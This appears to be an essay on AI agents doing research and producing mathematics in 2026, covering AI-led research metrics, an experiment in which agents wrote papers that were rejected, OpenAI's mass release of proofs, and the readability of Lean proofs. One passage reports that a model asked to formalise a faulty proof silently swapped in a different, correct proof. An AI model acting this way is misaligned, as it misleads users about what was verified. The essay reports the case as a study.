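By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a problem.

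Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July. But an AI system judged the outcomes, and the company left out the uncertain ones. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

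In September 2026, Anthropic used its own index to put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of research, which is consistent with the 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the work would take 74% as long, and the pace would rise by only about 35%.

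### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a fixed target. They obtained the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble those a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credit for experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the result like a conference submission.

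The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled the human authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents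 left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same faults, but the study doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

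### Skill or understanding

The agents may have failed because they didn't understand what makes an experiment convincing, or because they couldn't manage a long project. Losing track of time and exceeding the page limit look like a lack of skill, since a physicist can do both and still understand physics.

The weak experiments are harder to classify. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later complained about, such as the hand-picked data, so the agents had the information they needed. But the reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Someone who understands why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion can tell which of its faults matter. The agents' failure to do so suggests a gap in explanatory understanding, although a hurried researcher might also fix the small things first. Kirgis and colleagues disagree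 about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early idea.

Another experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could show an agent four study designs, ask which would settle the question, and then ask whether the answer would change with ten times as much data. Answering these questions requires no project management. An agent that answers them well but still wastes its six days lacks skill, whereas one that gives wrong answers when the details change lacks understanding. Researchers could also let a person do the scheduling and leave every scientific decision to the agent. If the papers got no better, bad planning was not the main problem. Dennett would expect some cases to remain unclear, because he thinks comprehension consists of many such skills working together.

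The rejected papers fit Deutsch's view that design without explanations soon gets stuck. His view is harder to reconcile with what has happened in mathematics.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow allow a flow that starts out smooth to break down after a finite time. The company's unreleased model produced a proof that they do.

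On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from this model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so OpenAI claimed a result for about 9% of them. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

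Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release four days later. By their count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. For 42%, there was a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

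People had barely begun to check the papers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings, and that experts typically need months or years to review a major result.

A person who gets a proof from a machine may not be an expert. An amateur led the solution of Erdős Problem 1196, one of many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, with the help of an AI model.

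### What a checked proof establishes

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic axioms. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. This is more reliable than a tired referee, but it only shows that the proof establishes the theorem as written in the code. Someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's release. It should be easy for some results. The paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result takes nine lines.

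A proof can also be correct without explaining anything. A computer can prove that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000 by adding them. The total is 100² for a reason, which one can see by arranging dots in a square. To get from a square with *n* − 1 dots on each side to one with *n*, one adds an L-shaped border of

*n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1

dots, and this is the *n*th odd number. So each odd number completes the next square. The computer's addition is a valid proof, but it gives no hint of this reason, and a reader who checked every line would not know what to expect for the first 200 odd numbers.

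Translating a proof into Lean causes a further problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe what happened when a user gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem was that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative if *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factored *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This can't be right, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The user asked for this argument in Lean, but the model silently found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a different proof, which Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been wrong.

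Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the written proof bounds *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who work through the paper therefore aren't studying the proof that Lean checked, which exists only as code.

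### Proofs with few landmarks

The code is also hard to learn from. When human mathematicians find a useful step, they usually state it as a separate, named lemma and reuse it. *Lean Census* (2026) compares large libraries of Lean code on this practice. In the AI-generated libraries, each theorem has on average between 0.81 and 3.22 claims that appear only inside its own proof, where no other proof can use them. The range for human-written libraries is 0.21 to 0.64.

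In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much repetition writers avoid in their proofs. If a proof needs the same ten-line argument five times, proving it once and referring to it afterwards saves about forty lines. Aryal calculated what share of the possible saving the writers of each collection of proofs had achieved. The share was 73% for Mathlib, the main human-written library, and 31% for 96 of OpenAI's projects. Part of this gap comes from automated tools that fill in small steps at length, but without them the figures were still 86% and 55%. Leaving out intermediate claims would shorten 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

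Mathlib's contributors have spent years tidying their library, while OpenAI's proofs are closer to first drafts. So even if understanding is compression, this comparison doesn't fairly show that the model understood its proofs less well than mathematicians understand theirs. The figures are more informative about how easily people can follow the proofs. Readers can use named lemmas to see which steps are worth remembering, and OpenAI's proofs have fewer of them.

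In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that mathematicians can learn from research on how people understand software, since a Lean proof is a kind of program. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he analysed what programmers said aloud as they maintained code. Maintenance is a good test of comprehension because a programmer who doesn't know the purpose of a program's parts is likely to break it when changing it. Mathematicians could likewise test their grasp of an AI's proof by dropping one of its assumptions and working out which steps fail.

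### What readers report

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, discovered in October that one of OpenAI's proofs affected his research. It settled a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which spared him some technical difficulties. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, he thinks it is good to have the problem solved. But in late November he still didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that nobody had finished checking it. Kim is in much the same position as an engineer with the unexplained chip, except that he can't test the proof the way she can test her chip.

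Others have had trouble with the writing. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University, whose senior colleague tried to read the paper about one of his favourite problems and told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October criticised how AI companies were handling their results. Hindustan Times describes the companies' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds".

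Sometimes people can't follow a proof because they aren't allowed to see it. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy had a better experience with AI. He says it helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would probably have died without knowing the answer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already inspired further work by others, although the company has an interest in saying so.

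Some people use AI systems to find proofs but still read part of the work themselves. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), agents found the proofs, drafted the text and translated it into Lean. The human author chose the questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, checked the main Lean definitions and statements, and relied on Lean for most of the technical details. One person can take responsibility for a long paper this way without following every step, but only if they have time to read it.

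Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says it is crucial in mathematics to know why something is true as well as what is true. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that AI had produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Vedomosti reports that experts were still assessing the proof, although some members of the Lean community were already fully confident that it was correct. Alpöge said it was strange that answers now often arrive before explanations. Caraiani called the result largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people had created. If she is right, mathematicians already know many of the ideas they would need to understand it.

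### Speed, volume and depth

These reports don't yet show whether the results are too deep for people to follow or merely come too fast for them to keep up. Speed is part of the problem, since the model takes a few hours to produce a result that experts may take months to review. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, writes that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, yet makes the author only about 50% more productive. One reason is that doing mathematics includes understanding it, which limits how fast a person can go, however good the AI is. dynomight still expects that people could work much faster while staying involved.

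The volume of the work is a bigger obstacle. One mathematician who spent a month on each of the 722 manuscripts would need 60 years to read them all. Mathematicians can divide them up, but few people are qualified to judge any one of them, and some of the manuscripts depend on others. For example, the release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed. The largest AI-generated library in *Lean Census* has 6.5 million lines, which would take one person nine years to read at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year.

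The same thing is happening with software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Much of that code is probably easy to understand, so people are falling behind because of its volume rather than its difficulty.

The best evidence for depth is Kim's remark that perhaps nobody understands the Hodge proof. But he made it within two months of the proof's release, and mathematicians have needed much longer to understand difficult work by people. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts took about three years to conclude that it was complete. Poor writing can also make a proof seem deeper than it is. The zeta-function paper, which someone edited for readability, presents its main contribution as a way to combine two existing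 methods, and other mathematicians have already built on it. If specialists can follow the Hodge proof once someone has rewritten it clearly, then depth wasn't what made it difficult.

Research on chess shows that people can learn ideas that a machine found first. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were missing from human games. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. The players first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

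Four players are too few to show how well this would work for others, and finding AlphaZero's moves more often doesn't prove that the grandmasters could explain them. The researchers also made the task easier by keeping only concepts they could teach to another neural network. If AlphaZero had any ideas too deep to teach, this step would probably have removed them before a grandmaster saw them.
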